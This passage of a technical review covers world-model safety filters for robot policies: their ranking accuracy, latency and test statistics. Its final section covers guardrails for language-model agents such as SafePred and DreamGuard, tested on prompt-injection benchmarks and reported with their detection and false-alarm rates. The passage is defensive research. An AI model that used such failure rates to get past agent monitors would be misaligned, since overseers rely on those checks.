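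Within a decision, the five critics that received the action scored only 0.551 to 0.560. At contested decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Training one critic specifically to rank candidates made no measurable difference.

Models that predict the future did no better. A learned model of object motion had a within-decision AUROC of 0.571, and a latent world model in the style of DINO-WM scored 0.46 and 0.45 on the two LIBERO suites. The video model Cosmos Policy predicted where disturbed objects would end up with a median error of 6.5 mm, which was worse than the 5.8 mm error from assuming they would not move. Its predicted frames led to a safe choice in 42% of 26 decisions, compared with 34% by chance. Real future frames led to a safe choice in only 65%, so better video alone would not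 have solved the problem.

The collision predictor in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* fits this pattern. It had a pooled AUROC of 0.88, and a version that didn't receive the action still reached 0.84. The researchers planned an offline test of whether the model's chosen candidates were safer than the policy's first choice, but did not run it.

### How accurate the object positions must be

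Bolla tested how much error a filter can tolerate by keeping the exact simulator but shifting the objects' starting positions. In an offline test on LIBERO-Spatial with a median shift of 2.35 mm, the filter still detected unsafe nominal chunks with an AUROC of 0.95. It chose a safe replacement in 61% of contested decisions, down from 100%; 28% would be expected by chance.

In complete runs, a median shift of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10, although the 34% loss is uncertain because its interval overlaps the exact filter's. Part of the loss came from the displacement check. If the shift places a cup more than 5 mm from its starting point, the limit already counts as broken and the simulator can't register a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses were 39% and 21%.

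The filter did worse with real position estimators than their median errors suggested. A network that located objects from images had a median error of 0.56 mm on objects outside the task, but its 90th-percentile error was 3.4 mm. With its positions, the filter kept 6.5 points less of the safety gain than with random shifts of a similar median size. The network's errors were larger on the objects that the robot handled, and at a quarter of decisions they made it look as if a limit had already been broken. FoundationPose, an existing object tracker, had median errors of about 1.2 mm on LIBERO-Spatial. With its positions, the filter kept 31% of the 26 rescues it made with true positions.

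A builder should therefore measure the largest errors as well as the typical ones, and measure them separately for objects in the gripper.

### How much of the gain came from fallbacks

When all 16 candidates were unsafe, Bolla's filter could use one of two fallbacks: lifting the gripper by about 2 cm, or lifting it while moving away from the nearest object outside the task. Bolla tested each part of the filter alone with π0.5:

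| Version | Safety rate compared with the full filter, LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, no fallbacks | 5.8 points lower | 9.5 points lower |
| Fallbacks, no ranking | 0.8 points lower | 3.5 points lower |

The differences in the second row are small enough to be due to chance. The version in that row tried the two fallbacks whenever the nominal chunk was unsafe and never considered the policy's other samples. It reduced task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. For this policy, ranking many candidates added little safety once the robot had two simple escape movements. Bolla didn't run this comparison for the other policies. The filter also still needed an accurate prediction to compare the nominal chunk with each fallback.

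Moving the arm before sampling again also worked better than only sampling again. In 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe, only sampling again produced a safe candidate 6% of the time, compared with 76% when the arm moved first.

### Limits of the study

The study is a workshop paper by one author, and all its results come from simulation. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, or 3.6%, were contested, and all came from one policy, so the critics had few examples to learn ranking from. In a later check, using more of the contested decisions improved within-decision ranking slightly but did not measurably increase the share of safe choices. More varied examples might help more. These models ranked poorly, but the results don't show that every learned model would. The estimates of how much position error the offline displacement test tolerates come from only 18 decisions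 for LIBERO-Spatial and 12 for LIBERO-10.

The exact filter was also too slow for a moving robot. The robot executes 0.25 seconds of motion per decision, but on a machine with eight virtual processors, one decision took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average if the nominal chunk passed and 5 to 8 seconds if it didn't.

### Results that favour learned selection

*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved a frozen policy by ranking its candidate actions with a learned network, which takes about a millisecond. The network learns from successful and failed runs to score the policy's internal representation of each candidate. It gives more weight to states where the policy's samples differ widely, such as the moment before a grasp. Choosing the best of 16 samples raised the success rate of π0.5 on RoboCasa from 43.1% to 54.7%, while choosing at random gave 44.1%. On a real arm, the success rate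 rose from 58.3% to 71.9%, or 13 more successes in 96 episodes.

These results measure task success, and there is little reason to assume they carry over to safety. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour and reports that, across benchmarks with a separate safety check, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Bolla did not test Park and colleagues' method, but found that giving more weight to contested decisions did not measurably improve the safety critics.

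*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* reports a safety benefit without imagined rollouts. When an alarm goes off, its method ranks a few candidate actions by the policy's preference, a local safety score and an estimate of whether the task can still be completed. Otherwise, it uses the policy's action. Across six simulated settings, the average safety cost fell by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 points of what the policy achieved alone. The wide range makes it hard to predict the benefit in a new setting.

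A critic that ranks actions poorly on average can also be good enough when the important differences are large. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The critic correctly ordered only 57% of pairs of actions from the same state, but 71% of the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between its scores. In 12 pairs, one action had led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly. The success rate was 56.9% with majority voting and 70.4% when the agent chose among four actions using the critic's value of the true next state. It was 66.4% when a learned world model predicted the next state instead.

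A text agent can often recover from a poor choice within its 40 steps, but a robot can't undo a broken glass. The result still suggests that a builder should check ranking accuracy separately for large and small gaps. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) treat two actions as indistinguishable if their predicted scores differ by no more than twice the model's estimated error. They also compute a certificate from that error and from how well the training data cover the actions. In simulated block pushing, decisions that the certificate marked as trustworthy lost an average of 0.06 compared with the best action, while the others lost 0.38. The visual quality of the predicted video did not show which decisions were good.

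### A test procedure

A team can combine these measurements into one series of tests:

1. Save decisions from runs of the frozen policy. In a simulator, execute every candidate from each saved state and label the outcome.
2. Calculate the within-decision AUROC. At contested decisions with an unsafe nominal chunk, count how often the filter picks a safe candidate.
3. Compare the results with random choice, perfect choice and a model that receives the state but not the action.
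4. Run complete episodes in pairs, with and without the filter, using the same layouts and sampling noise. Count the episodes fixed and broken.
5. Repeat the pairs with the ranking removed and then with the fallbacks removed.
6. Repeat them again with altered physics and with delayed observations.

On a real robot, the first step is only approximate because nobody can restore a scene exactly. A team can return the objects to marked positions and try a few candidates from each arrangement.

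The tests should use imagined rollouts if the filter will use them, because a safety classifier may be less accurate on generated images than on real ones. Wan and colleagues cite a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between real and generated images. The team should also choose the filter's threshold on one set of recordings and measure errors on another. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a threshold chosen to catch 90% of collisions in the validation data caught 86% in the test data.

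Pairing makes a small effect easier to detect because most differences between layouts cancel out. If the filter had no effect, each changed pair would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, so the chance of six fixed and none broken would be 1 in 64. This assumes that the pairs are independent. Runs from the same layout or task often aren't, so Bolla calculated the intervals by resampling whole layouts. For RoboCasa, resampling whole tasks instead widened the interval from 23.4–39.3 points to 10.5–52.7.

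Some of the differences within a pair can come from the test setup. Bolla checked for this by running the lookahead but always executing the nominal chunk. Safety differed from that of the policy alone in one of 200 pairs, and success differed in none.

The most useful single figure is the share of episodes that are both safe and successful, because a low safety cost can mean that the robot stopped before finishing the task. In one navigation episode in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, a safety method that ended early had a safety cost of 3 but never reached the goal, while the paper's proposed method reached it with a safety cost of 11. With π0.5, Bolla's filter raised the share of safe and successful episodes from 86.5% to 97.0% on LIBERO-Spatial and from 62.0% to 81.5% on LIBERO-10, even though overall task success on LIBERO-10 fell.

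For the physics test, the team changes friction, weight or motor strength in the test environment but not in the world model. In Bolla's offline test on LIBERO-10, the filter picked a safe action in 69% of decisions when friction was reduced by 10%, and in 64% when it was increased by 10%. With a median position error of 9.42 mm, the filter picked a safe action in 82% of decisions, and chance was 44%. A test that varies only object positions could therefore miss the filter's greater sensitivity to friction errors.

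In the delay test, the filter receives observations that are several steps old. If the gripper moves at 0.2 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts it 20 mm from where the filter assumes it is, which is four times Bolla's displacement limit. The team should report each condition separately, since an average could hide a filter that fails whenever observations are delayed.

### How many clean episodes are enough

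A filter can improve safety in every paired test and still leave the robot too dangerous to use. With the exact simulator, 12 of the 200 filtered π0.5 episodes on LIBERO-10 were unsafe. Evaluators need to measure the absolute violation rate separately, which takes many episodes when violations are rare.

If each episode has a probability $p$ of a violation and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

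$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

300 episodes without a violation support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% requires 3,000. After one violation, the upper bound on the rate is about $4.7/n$ for $n$ episodes, so 300 episodes support only a claim of 1.6%, and a claim of 1% requires about 475.

A good filter can easily fail such a test. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 episodes without a violation. A team should therefore plan for more episodes and decide in advance how many violations it will accept.

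Repeated runs in the same place provide less evidence than runs in different places. If the 300 episodes consist of 30 runs in each of ten kitchens, and the layout alone determines whether the robot breaks something, the test contains only ten independent cases and the upper bound is 26% of kitchens. The count also restarts whenever the team changes the threshold, the world model or the policy, because the earlier episodes tested a different system.

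The bound applies to each episode, so the acceptable violation rate depends on how many tasks the robot does. At a rate of 1%, a robot that does 100 tasks a day causes one violation a day on average.

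## Keeping the computation within the control period

A filter can pass all of these tests in a simulator, which pauses while the filter computes, and still be too slow for a robot. Bolla's exact filter took up to eight seconds to choose a quarter of a second of motion.

A robot's controller sends commands at a fixed rate, and the time between two commands is the control period. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a robot that uses a learned verifier to score action chunks sampled from a policy. The robot's control rate is 15 Hz, so a new action is due every 67 ms.

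### The cost of one decision

The time for one decision is roughly

$$T \approx T_{\text{fixed}} + \frac{K \times H \times D \times c}{P}$$

$K$ is the number of candidates, $H$ the number of predicted steps per candidate, $D$ the number of denoising steps per predicted step (1 if the model doesn't use diffusion), $c$ the time for one network pass, and $P$ the speed-up from running passes in parallel. $T_{\text{fixed}}$ is the time for work the system does once, such as encoding the camera image.

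Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, timed a latent world model with 30 million parameters. One 16-step rollout takes 9.5 ms, or about 0.59 ms per step. At that speed, 256 rollouts in a row would take 2.4 seconds. As one batch they take 44 ms, so $P$ is about 55:

$$\frac{256 \times 16 \times 1 \times 0.59 \text{ ms}}{55} \approx 44 \text{ ms}$$

This fits within a 67 ms control period.

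For a video diffusion model, take invented but ordinary numbers. The model generates all the frames for a chunk as one block, so $H = 1$, and needs ten denoising steps of 50 ms each. With 16 candidates, four at a time, the decision takes

$$\frac{16 \times 1 \times 10 \times 50 \text{ ms}}{4} = 2{,}000 \text{ ms}$$

or 30 control periods. Enough hardware to run all 16 at once would cut this to 500 ms. Adding still more would not help unless it sped up the single pass, because each denoising step needs the result of the previous one. The steps of a latent rollout also have to run in order.

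### Latency and total computation

Latency is the time from an observation to the action chosen from it. Parallel hardware reduces latency, but the number of network passes and most of the computation stay the same. In Crosby and colleagues' example, a batch of 256 rollouts takes almost five times as long as a single rollout, while throughput rises from about 105 rollouts per second to 5,800.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports timings for its design on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that fits on a robot, and on an RTX 4090 graphics card reached over a local network. On the Jetson, encoding takes 78 ms, each of the 16 candidates takes 31 ms and the shield takes 14 ms. The total of 588 ms is close to the measured median of 590 ms. The RTX 4090 cuts the median to 165 ms but draws 310 watts instead of 48. If the power draw is steady, one decision uses about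 51 joules on the RTX 4090 and 28 on the Jetson.

The slowest decision times matter more than the median. In the same test, one decision in 100 took at least 870 ms on the Jetson and 310 ms over the network.

Executing actions in chunks gives the system more time to compute each decision. If the robot executes four actions per decision at 15 Hz, the system has 267 ms. Crosby and colleagues' full planning cycle takes 108 ms and a query to their diffusion policy takes another 180 ms, for a total of 288 ms, which is slightly too slow.

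A robot can also have a high control rate while acting on old images. In *RynnWorld-4D* (2026), a policy uses features from a video world model that takes 1.1 seconds per pass. Each pass yields ten actions, which the robot executes while the next pass runs, so it performs about nine actions per second. When it reaches the tenth action, the image used to compute that action is about 2.2 seconds old.

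### When the answer comes late

If the robot keeps moving during the computation, every rollout starts from a position it has already left, just as with a delayed camera image. In the 590 ms the Jetson takes, a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s travels 118 mm.

A delay $\tau$ also adds $v\tau$ to the stopping distance. The cart from the earlier examples can stop from 2 m/s within 2 m, but it needs 3 m if the decision takes half a second.

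The robot can hold its position while the system computes, but this keeps the observation valid only if nothing else moves, and holding still can be unsafe. Alternatively, the system can plan while the robot moves. The robot hand in *PlayPolicy* (2026) keeps moving during the 134 ms the system takes to sample and evaluate 1,024 candidates, and control runs at 15 to 18 Hz. Since the actions the robot will execute in the meantime are already known, a builder can use the world model to predict the state when the new actions take over and start the candidates' rollouts there. This adds a few prediction steps, and their error, to each decision.

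A ranking also needs an expiry time. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* sets it at 300 ms, after which the robot continues with the policy's proposals and the shield. This limit makes sense only for the networked version, since the Jetson's median latency exceeds it. The reported timeout rate of 0.4% over the network is hard to reconcile with a 99th percentile of 310 ms, which would put at least 1% of responses past the limit. Dropping a late ranking is acceptable in that design because the shield runs on the robot every time. If the world model is the only check against spills, a late ranking should trigger the fallback instead.

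Computation delays an action by a whole number of control periods, so saving 10 ms can remove a full period of delay or none. In *Looking Back to Move Forward*, scoring finished candidates took extra time but didn't add a period of delay, while guiding the sampling added one.

### Making each prediction cheaper

Predicting in latent space avoids generating images. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports that V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to plan one action, while a video-generating model takes about four minutes. Both figures are for a full search. Scoring a fixed set of candidates is much faster. In *SAGE* (2026), comparing 64 candidates in latent space adds 48 to 66 ms to a decision that supplies 15 actions. But a latent state can omit the hazard, as with the movable block in the maze, and nobody can check it by eye.

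A system can also save time by running only part of a video model. The system in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) makes a single pass through the network and reads its internal features without generating frames. It takes 331 ms to produce a plan on an H800, a data-centre GPU. A safety filter can't use this method if its judge needs images.

Using fewer denoising steps makes video generation faster. Developers usually train a student model to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many. The student's images may be blurred or contain artefacts, which matters when a movement of a few millimetres is a violation.

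Pruning candidates reduces the policy's computation time. The system in *Looking Back to Move Forward* scores four candidates early in denoising and finishes only the best ones, which saves 30 to 40 ms but may discard a candidate that would have turned out safe. Reusing cached results and compiling the code saved another 30 to 40 ms without that risk.

Shortening the horizon reduces computation even more. The filter in *When World Models Lie* looks only one step ahead and relies on the safety value for everything later, so errors in that value matter more than they would with a longer horizon.

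### Imagining less often

Bolla's filter rolls out the 15 alternatives only when the nominal chunk looks unsafe. If that happens at 5% of decisions, the average is 1.75 rollouts instead of 16. The worst case is still 16, and it occurs when the robot is closest to an accident. On parallel hardware, this worst case takes longer than running all 16 rollouts at once, because the alternatives start only after the nominal rollout finishes. If the filter wrongly passes the nominal chunk, it doesn't roll out the alternatives at all.

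Crosby and colleagues skip even the first rollout while the policy seems on course. A small set of networks estimates from the current state whether the policy will finish the task, and planning starts only when the estimate worsens. In simulation with π0.5, this raised success from 72.6% to 81.5% over 3,000 paired runs, turning 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. On a real arm that opened a lunchbox, success rose from 40% to 60%, although the computation left time for 20% fewer control steps. Waiting until the estimate worsens suits lost progress, which a robot can often recover, much better than it suits accidents such as knocking a glass off a table.

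*DreamAvoid* (2026) reserves imagination for critical phases, the one or two seconds before a decisive contact, such as a plug meeting its socket. The researchers had a vision-language model mark the start of these phases in 100 videos per task and trained a small trigger network on the marks. The trigger runs once per second in a separate process. When it fires, the arm holds its position while the system works through three stages:

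1. π0.5 produces eight chunks of 50 actions, with extra noise during denoising to make them more varied (0.093 seconds).
2. A distilled video model predicts the outcome of each chunk (2 seconds).
3. A value network estimates the progress in each video, and the arm executes the highest-scoring chunk (0.04 seconds).

One intervention takes 2.13 seconds, about three times as long as one ranking decision with generative predictive control in the same tests (0.69 seconds). But each run needs only one to three interventions, compared with 12 to 20 ranking decisions. The estimated total per run is 2.7 to 7.3 seconds with interventions and 8.3 to 13.9 seconds with ranking.

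Over 160 trials on four real tasks, the system succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.8% for π0.5 alone and 54.4% for constant ranking. The two ranking systems differ in their world models and scores as well as in the trigger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trigger's benefit. Without the extra sampling noise, the system's success rate was 57.5%.

On 80 held-out videos, the trigger missed four critical phases. Lowering its threshold reduced the misses to one but led to more interventions. Accidents outside the marked phases go unchecked, and each phase gets only one intervention.

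The system also has no safety condition. In 36 of 42 audited failures that followed an evaluated chunk, the chosen chunk had scored below a diagnostic threshold. The robot executed these chunks because the other candidates scored even lower. A fallback could have responded to the low scores, though the audit doesn't show how many successful chunks the same threshold would have rejected.

### Replacing the search with a linear model

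Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models*, don't compare candidates at all. They take one chunk from a frozen diffusion policy and compute small corrections to it. Their world model predicts

$$\hat Z = \bar Z + F\,\Delta A$$

$\Delta A$ contains the corrections to the next eight actions. $\bar Z$ is the predicted trajectory without corrections, and the matrix $F$ gives the effect of each correction on each later position or angle. A single network pass produces $\bar Z$ and $F$ from the recent history and the proposed chunk. Both can depend on these inputs in complicated ways, but they are fixed for a given decision, so the prediction is an affine function of $\Delta A$ (a constant plus a linear term).

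The system then solves

$$\min_{l \,\le\, \Delta A \,\le\, u}\ \lVert F\,\Delta A + \bar Z - Z^{\text{ref}}\rVert_Q^2 + \mathcal{R}(\Delta A)$$

where $Z^{\text{ref}}$ is the target trajectory, $Q$ weights the errors, $\mathcal{R}$ penalises large or abrupt corrections, and $l$ and $u$ limit them. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear limits is a quadratic program. This one is convex, so a standard solver can find the best correction without running the network again.

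Suppose a block will end 6 mm short of its target, and each millimetre of correction $x$ moves it 0.8 mm further. With a penalty of $0.16x^2$, the program minimises $(0.8x-6)^2+0.16x^2$. The best correction is 6 mm, which leaves the block 1.2 mm short. If the limit on corrections is 4 mm, the robot uses all 4 mm and the block ends 2.8 mm short. The robot applies only the first correction and solves the problem again at the next control step.

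Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the prediction error for smooth motion:

$$\text{error} \le \epsilon_0 + \epsilon_F \lVert \Delta A\rVert + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert \Delta A\rVert^2$$

$\epsilon_0$ is the error of the uncorrected prediction, $\epsilon_F$ is the error in $F$, and $\kappa$ measures how quickly the true response changes. Halving the correction cuts the last term to a quarter. The bound doesn't cover sudden changes, such as when a slightly larger correction tips a mug.

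The model learned from 256 to 512 runs of the frozen policy per task, with small disturbances to the actions. Wang and colleagues tested it on three simulated furniture-assembly tasks and the block-pushing task, with 192 episodes each:

| Method | Average success | Time added per control step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 27.1% | – |
| Ranking 100 candidates | 36.1% | 25.3 ms |
| Refining one sample in 24 gradient steps | 45.6% | 438.9 ms |
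| Action-affine model | 57.0% | 4.2 ms |

The adjustment takes 4.2 ms, including 1.8 ms for the network pass and 1 ms for the solver. It raises the average time per control step, including the policy, from 17.7 to 21.8 ms. The method succeeded more often than the best alternative on two of the assembly tasks and tied with it on the other two tasks.

Drawing the extra samples took 77% of ranking's time, while predictions took only 3.6 ms. With images, however, the world model took nearly all of generative predictive control's time. Builders should therefore measure where the time goes before optimising.

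The speed depends on having measured object positions, which a camera-based robot has to estimate, and no test used a real robot. The tests limited only the size of the corrections. The program could also include linear limits on predicted positions, such as keeping the gripper to the left of a line. Staying outside a circle around a mug isn't a linear limit, so a builder would have to choose in advance which side of the mug to pass. Small corrections also can't change a route around the left of the mug into one around the right.

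### Predicting the outcome in words

*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) predicts text instead of states or images. Its system, DILLO, gives a small language model the policy's internal representation of the scene and a proposed chunk. The small model generates a sentence about what will happen and a positive or negative verdict. It was trained on descriptions from a larger model that had access to the real outcome.

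DILLO judges five chunks in one batch and executes one with a positive verdict. This takes 0.26 seconds with one billion parameters and 0.38 seconds with four billion. The reported 14-fold speed-up compares 0.26 seconds with FOREWARN's published 3.7 seconds, measured on other tasks and a different graphics card. Most of the difference probably comes from DILLO using a smaller language model that generates less text, because FOREWARN's world model took only 0.1 seconds and its 11-billion-parameter language model took nearly all the rest. Pappa and colleagues instead attribute the speed-up to avoiding visual simulation.

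With the larger version, success rose from 65% to 80% on a simulated football task (three more successes in 20 episodes) and from 64% to 74% on LIBERO-10. On LIBERO-90, a suite of 90 tasks, success fell from 71.4% to 70.5%. The verdicts were right 91.4% of the time on the three MetaWorld tasks and about 87% of the time on the LIBERO suites.

DILLO's verdicts concern progress, so a safety filter would need new labels. It also doesn't predict a position or force from which to compute a margin. If all five verdicts are negative, DILLO executes one of the chunks anyway. It also needs access to the policy's internal representation, which rules out many hosted policies.

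### Measured times

These times come from different hardware and cover different work, so they show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking. The last column gives each time divided by the 67 ms control period.

| System | Work in one decision | Hardware | Task | Time | Periods at 15 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-affine model (Wang and colleagues) | Policy sampling and one correction | RTX 4090 | Simulated assembly and pushing | 22 ms | 0.3 |
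| *SAGE* | 64 candidates, latent | RTX 3090 | LIBERO, simulated | 89–122 ms | 1.3–1.8 |
| *PlayPolicy* | 1,024 candidates | RTX 5090 | Real hand moving a cube | 134 ms | 2 |
| *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* | 16 candidates, latent | RTX 4090 over a network | Timing test without a robot | 165 ms | 2.5 |
| The same | The same | Jetson AGX Orin | The same | 590 ms | 8.9 |
| DILLO (Pappa and colleagues) | 5 candidates, text | RTX 3090 | MetaWorld and LIBERO, simulated | 260–380 ms | 3.9–5.7 |
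| Crosby and colleagues | Policy query and latent search | RTX 5090 | Real arm opening a lunchbox | 288 ms | 4.3 |
| *DreamAvoid* | 8 candidates, video | RTX 4090 | Four real tasks, such as plugging in a charger | 2,133 ms | 32 |
| FOREWARN | 6 plans, latent and text | RTX A6000 | Three real tasks, such as serving a cup | 3,700 ms | 56 |

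## Using the method on language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads the state of a computer, outputs an action and repeats this until it finishes the task. The action may be a click, a terminal command or a tool call, which is a request to another program, for example to send an email. A web page or terminal usually stays the same while the safety filter computes, so slow predictions make tasks take longer and cost more, whereas with a moving robot arm they can make the chosen action out of date.

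### What each part becomes

| Part | Robot arm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Diffusion policy or VLA | A language model, often hosted by another company |
| Candidate | A chunk of motor commands | One click, command or tool call |
| World model | Predicts latent states or video | Usually another language model, which describes the next state in words |
| Safety condition | A margin, such as millimetres of displacement | Written rules, with a risk score for predicted violations |
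| Fallback | Stop or retreat | Refuse the action and ask the policy for another, or ask a person |

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a textual world model as

$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t})$$

where $c$ is a written description of the environment, $o_{\le t}$ the observations so far and $a_{\le t}$ the actions, including the proposed one. An observation may be terminal output, a tool's reply or an accessibility tree (a text list of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen). The Qwen Team trained its models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, mainly to simulate environments for training agents, but a filter can make the same prediction before an action.

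### A clean-up with four candidates

Suppose that a user asks an agent to free 5 GB on a server. The rules forbid deleting the only copy of any data and require 90 days of logs. With invented predictions and scores:

| Candidate | Predicted outcome | Space freed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old experiment results | The only copy disappears | 40 GB | 0.9 |
| Delete all log files | The server runs normally, but nobody can trace last month's changes | 15 GB | 0.8 |
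| Clear the cache of downloaded packages | The next installation takes longer | 8 GB | 0.1 |
| List the folders by size | Nothing changes | 0 GB | 0.0 |

With a risk limit of 0.7, the agent clears the cache. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses log deletion as an example of delayed harm, because it looks like routine maintenance until someone needs the logs for an audit.

The first prediction depends on whether a backup exists, which a folder listing doesn't show. If the world model wrongly predicts that one exists, it will rate the deletion as low-risk. The agent can avoid this by checking for a backup first, which changes nothing on the server. Builders should therefore include ways to gather information among the candidates. Moving files to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them also makes a mistake reversible, though it frees space only if the folder is on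 another disk.

### How predicting text differs from predicting motion

A language model has already been trained on manuals and code, so it can often predict what a command does without training on the agent's own runs. These predictions are still unreliable. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of textual world models, describes a 2024 test on text games in which strong models of the time were only modestly accurate at predicting non-trivial changes. Changes that the environment made by itself and changes that involved arithmetic were especially hard to predict.

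An accurate description can also omit what matters. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) shows how a short summary may leave out the one change that distinguishes two actions, while a full accessibility tree surrounds it with unchanged text. In training, a judge sees the predicted description and two real next states, one from the proposed action and one from an alternative at the same decision. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the state from the proposed action. The 7,730 decisions in the data, each with several recorded actions, yield 30,920 such pairs.

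This trains a form of within-state ranking, and it improved task success on a web benchmark. However, the reward doesn't depend on safety. If one action opens a confirmation page and also emails a file to a stranger, the judge may be able to pick the right state from a description of the page alone.

The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) learned to predict the meaning of the next state and omit item numbers. That helps it generalise, but a filter for deletions needs a prediction that identifies the exact file an action will delete.

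Outcomes are also more open-ended, since a customer can reply to a message in many ways. The same model generates several plausible replies and then predicts one of them. A filter should test all of these replies against the rules, because the most likely one may be harmless while another leads the agent to disclose private data.

Many digital actions are irreversible and give no physical warning. A robot arm's safety margin shrinks gradually as it approaches a glass, but an email has no intermediate state between unsent and sent. Waiting is usually a safe fallback because nothing is falling or spilling, though it is less safe halfway through a database update.

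The policy and the world model may also share blind spots, especially if they are the same language model. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action in 2% of its decisions. If the world model's errors are independent of the policy's and it misses 10% of these actions, the agent executes an unsafe action in 0.2% of decisions. If instead 60% of the unsafe proposals come from a misunderstanding that the world model shares, and it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, the rate is 1.28%. Malicious text on a web page can also mislead both models if both read the page.

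### SafePred

SafePred uses a language model as the world model for agents that operate a computer. At each step, the model receives the screen's accessibility tree, the proposed action, the task, the written rules, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. It then works in three stages:

1. It describes the immediate change on the screen and the action's likely effect on the rest of the task. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one.
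2. It lists the rules that the action would break and assigns a risk score.
3. If the score exceeds 0.7, it explains the problem and suggests an alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new action, which goes through the same check.

In one example, an agent writes a script that needs administrator rights and is about to type the word "password" at the password prompt. SafePred blocks this, and the agent waits for the user to enter the real password.

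In four worked cases, every blocked action scored 0.8 and every accepted one 0.0, so the score behaved much like a yes-or-no answer. The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but has no fallback for when they run out.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks. Some contain prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in content that the agent reads), and in others the agent may cause harm on its own. WASP tests prompt injection on websites. HarmonyGuard, the strongest baseline on WASP, checks actions against the rules without predicting their consequences.

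| Guardrail | OS-Harm: compliant | OS-Harm: successful | WASP: compliant | WASP: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Another language model judged compliance, and on OS-Harm it also judged success. SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as the unprotected agent. Its average latency was three times the unprotected agent's and similar to HarmonyGuard's.

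The results for delayed harm are weaker than reported. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classify as long-term risks, the number of compliant runs rose from 41 to 44. The reported success rate for these tasks is 35%, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that rate, and it matches the rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the 24 successes on the other 56 tasks from the overall 35 leaves 11 out of 44, only one more than without a guardrail. Nearly all the improvement in task success therefore came from tasks with immediate risks.

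On recorded WASP runs, SafePred labelled 90.6% of individual actions correctly, only slightly more than HarmonyGuard's 89.5%. SafePred's advice and revised plans may therefore explain much of its lead in complete runs.

A smaller version, SafePred-8B, learned from larger models' predictions on OS-Harm and reached 94% compliance and 23% success on the same benchmark. Because its training and test tasks overlap, these figures are weak evidence of how it would handle new tasks.

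### DreamGuard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts latent states without generating text. A frozen language model with four billion parameters converts the task, the observation and the proposed action into vectors. A small recurrent network, similar to the Dreamer models for robots, combines these vectors with its memory of earlier steps and predicts the next latent state.

Two more networks read that state. One estimates whether the action is immediately hazardous, and the other estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard. The second network's training target is 1 for the step immediately before a hazard, 0.51 two steps before, and 0.26 three steps before. This lets the network learn from actions that look harmless on their own, such as moving a confidential file into a folder that the agent later shares publicly.

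DreamGuard combines the immediate risk with two running averages of the longer-term risk:

$$S_t = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i p_i)$$

The $p_i$ are the three estimates and the $w_i$ are their weights, with each product $w_i p_i$ kept between 0 and 1. If all the weights are 1, estimates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give a score of 0.79, so several moderate estimates can produce a high score. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate risk is above one threshold, and puts it on hold if the combined score is above another. Conformal calibration on safe runs sets both thresholds. DreamGuard doesn't suggest a replacement action.

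Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated it on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false alarms on AgentDojo show that a threshold calibrated on one set of tasks may not suit another. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs in SafetyDrift but only 34.8% of those in ASSE-Security.

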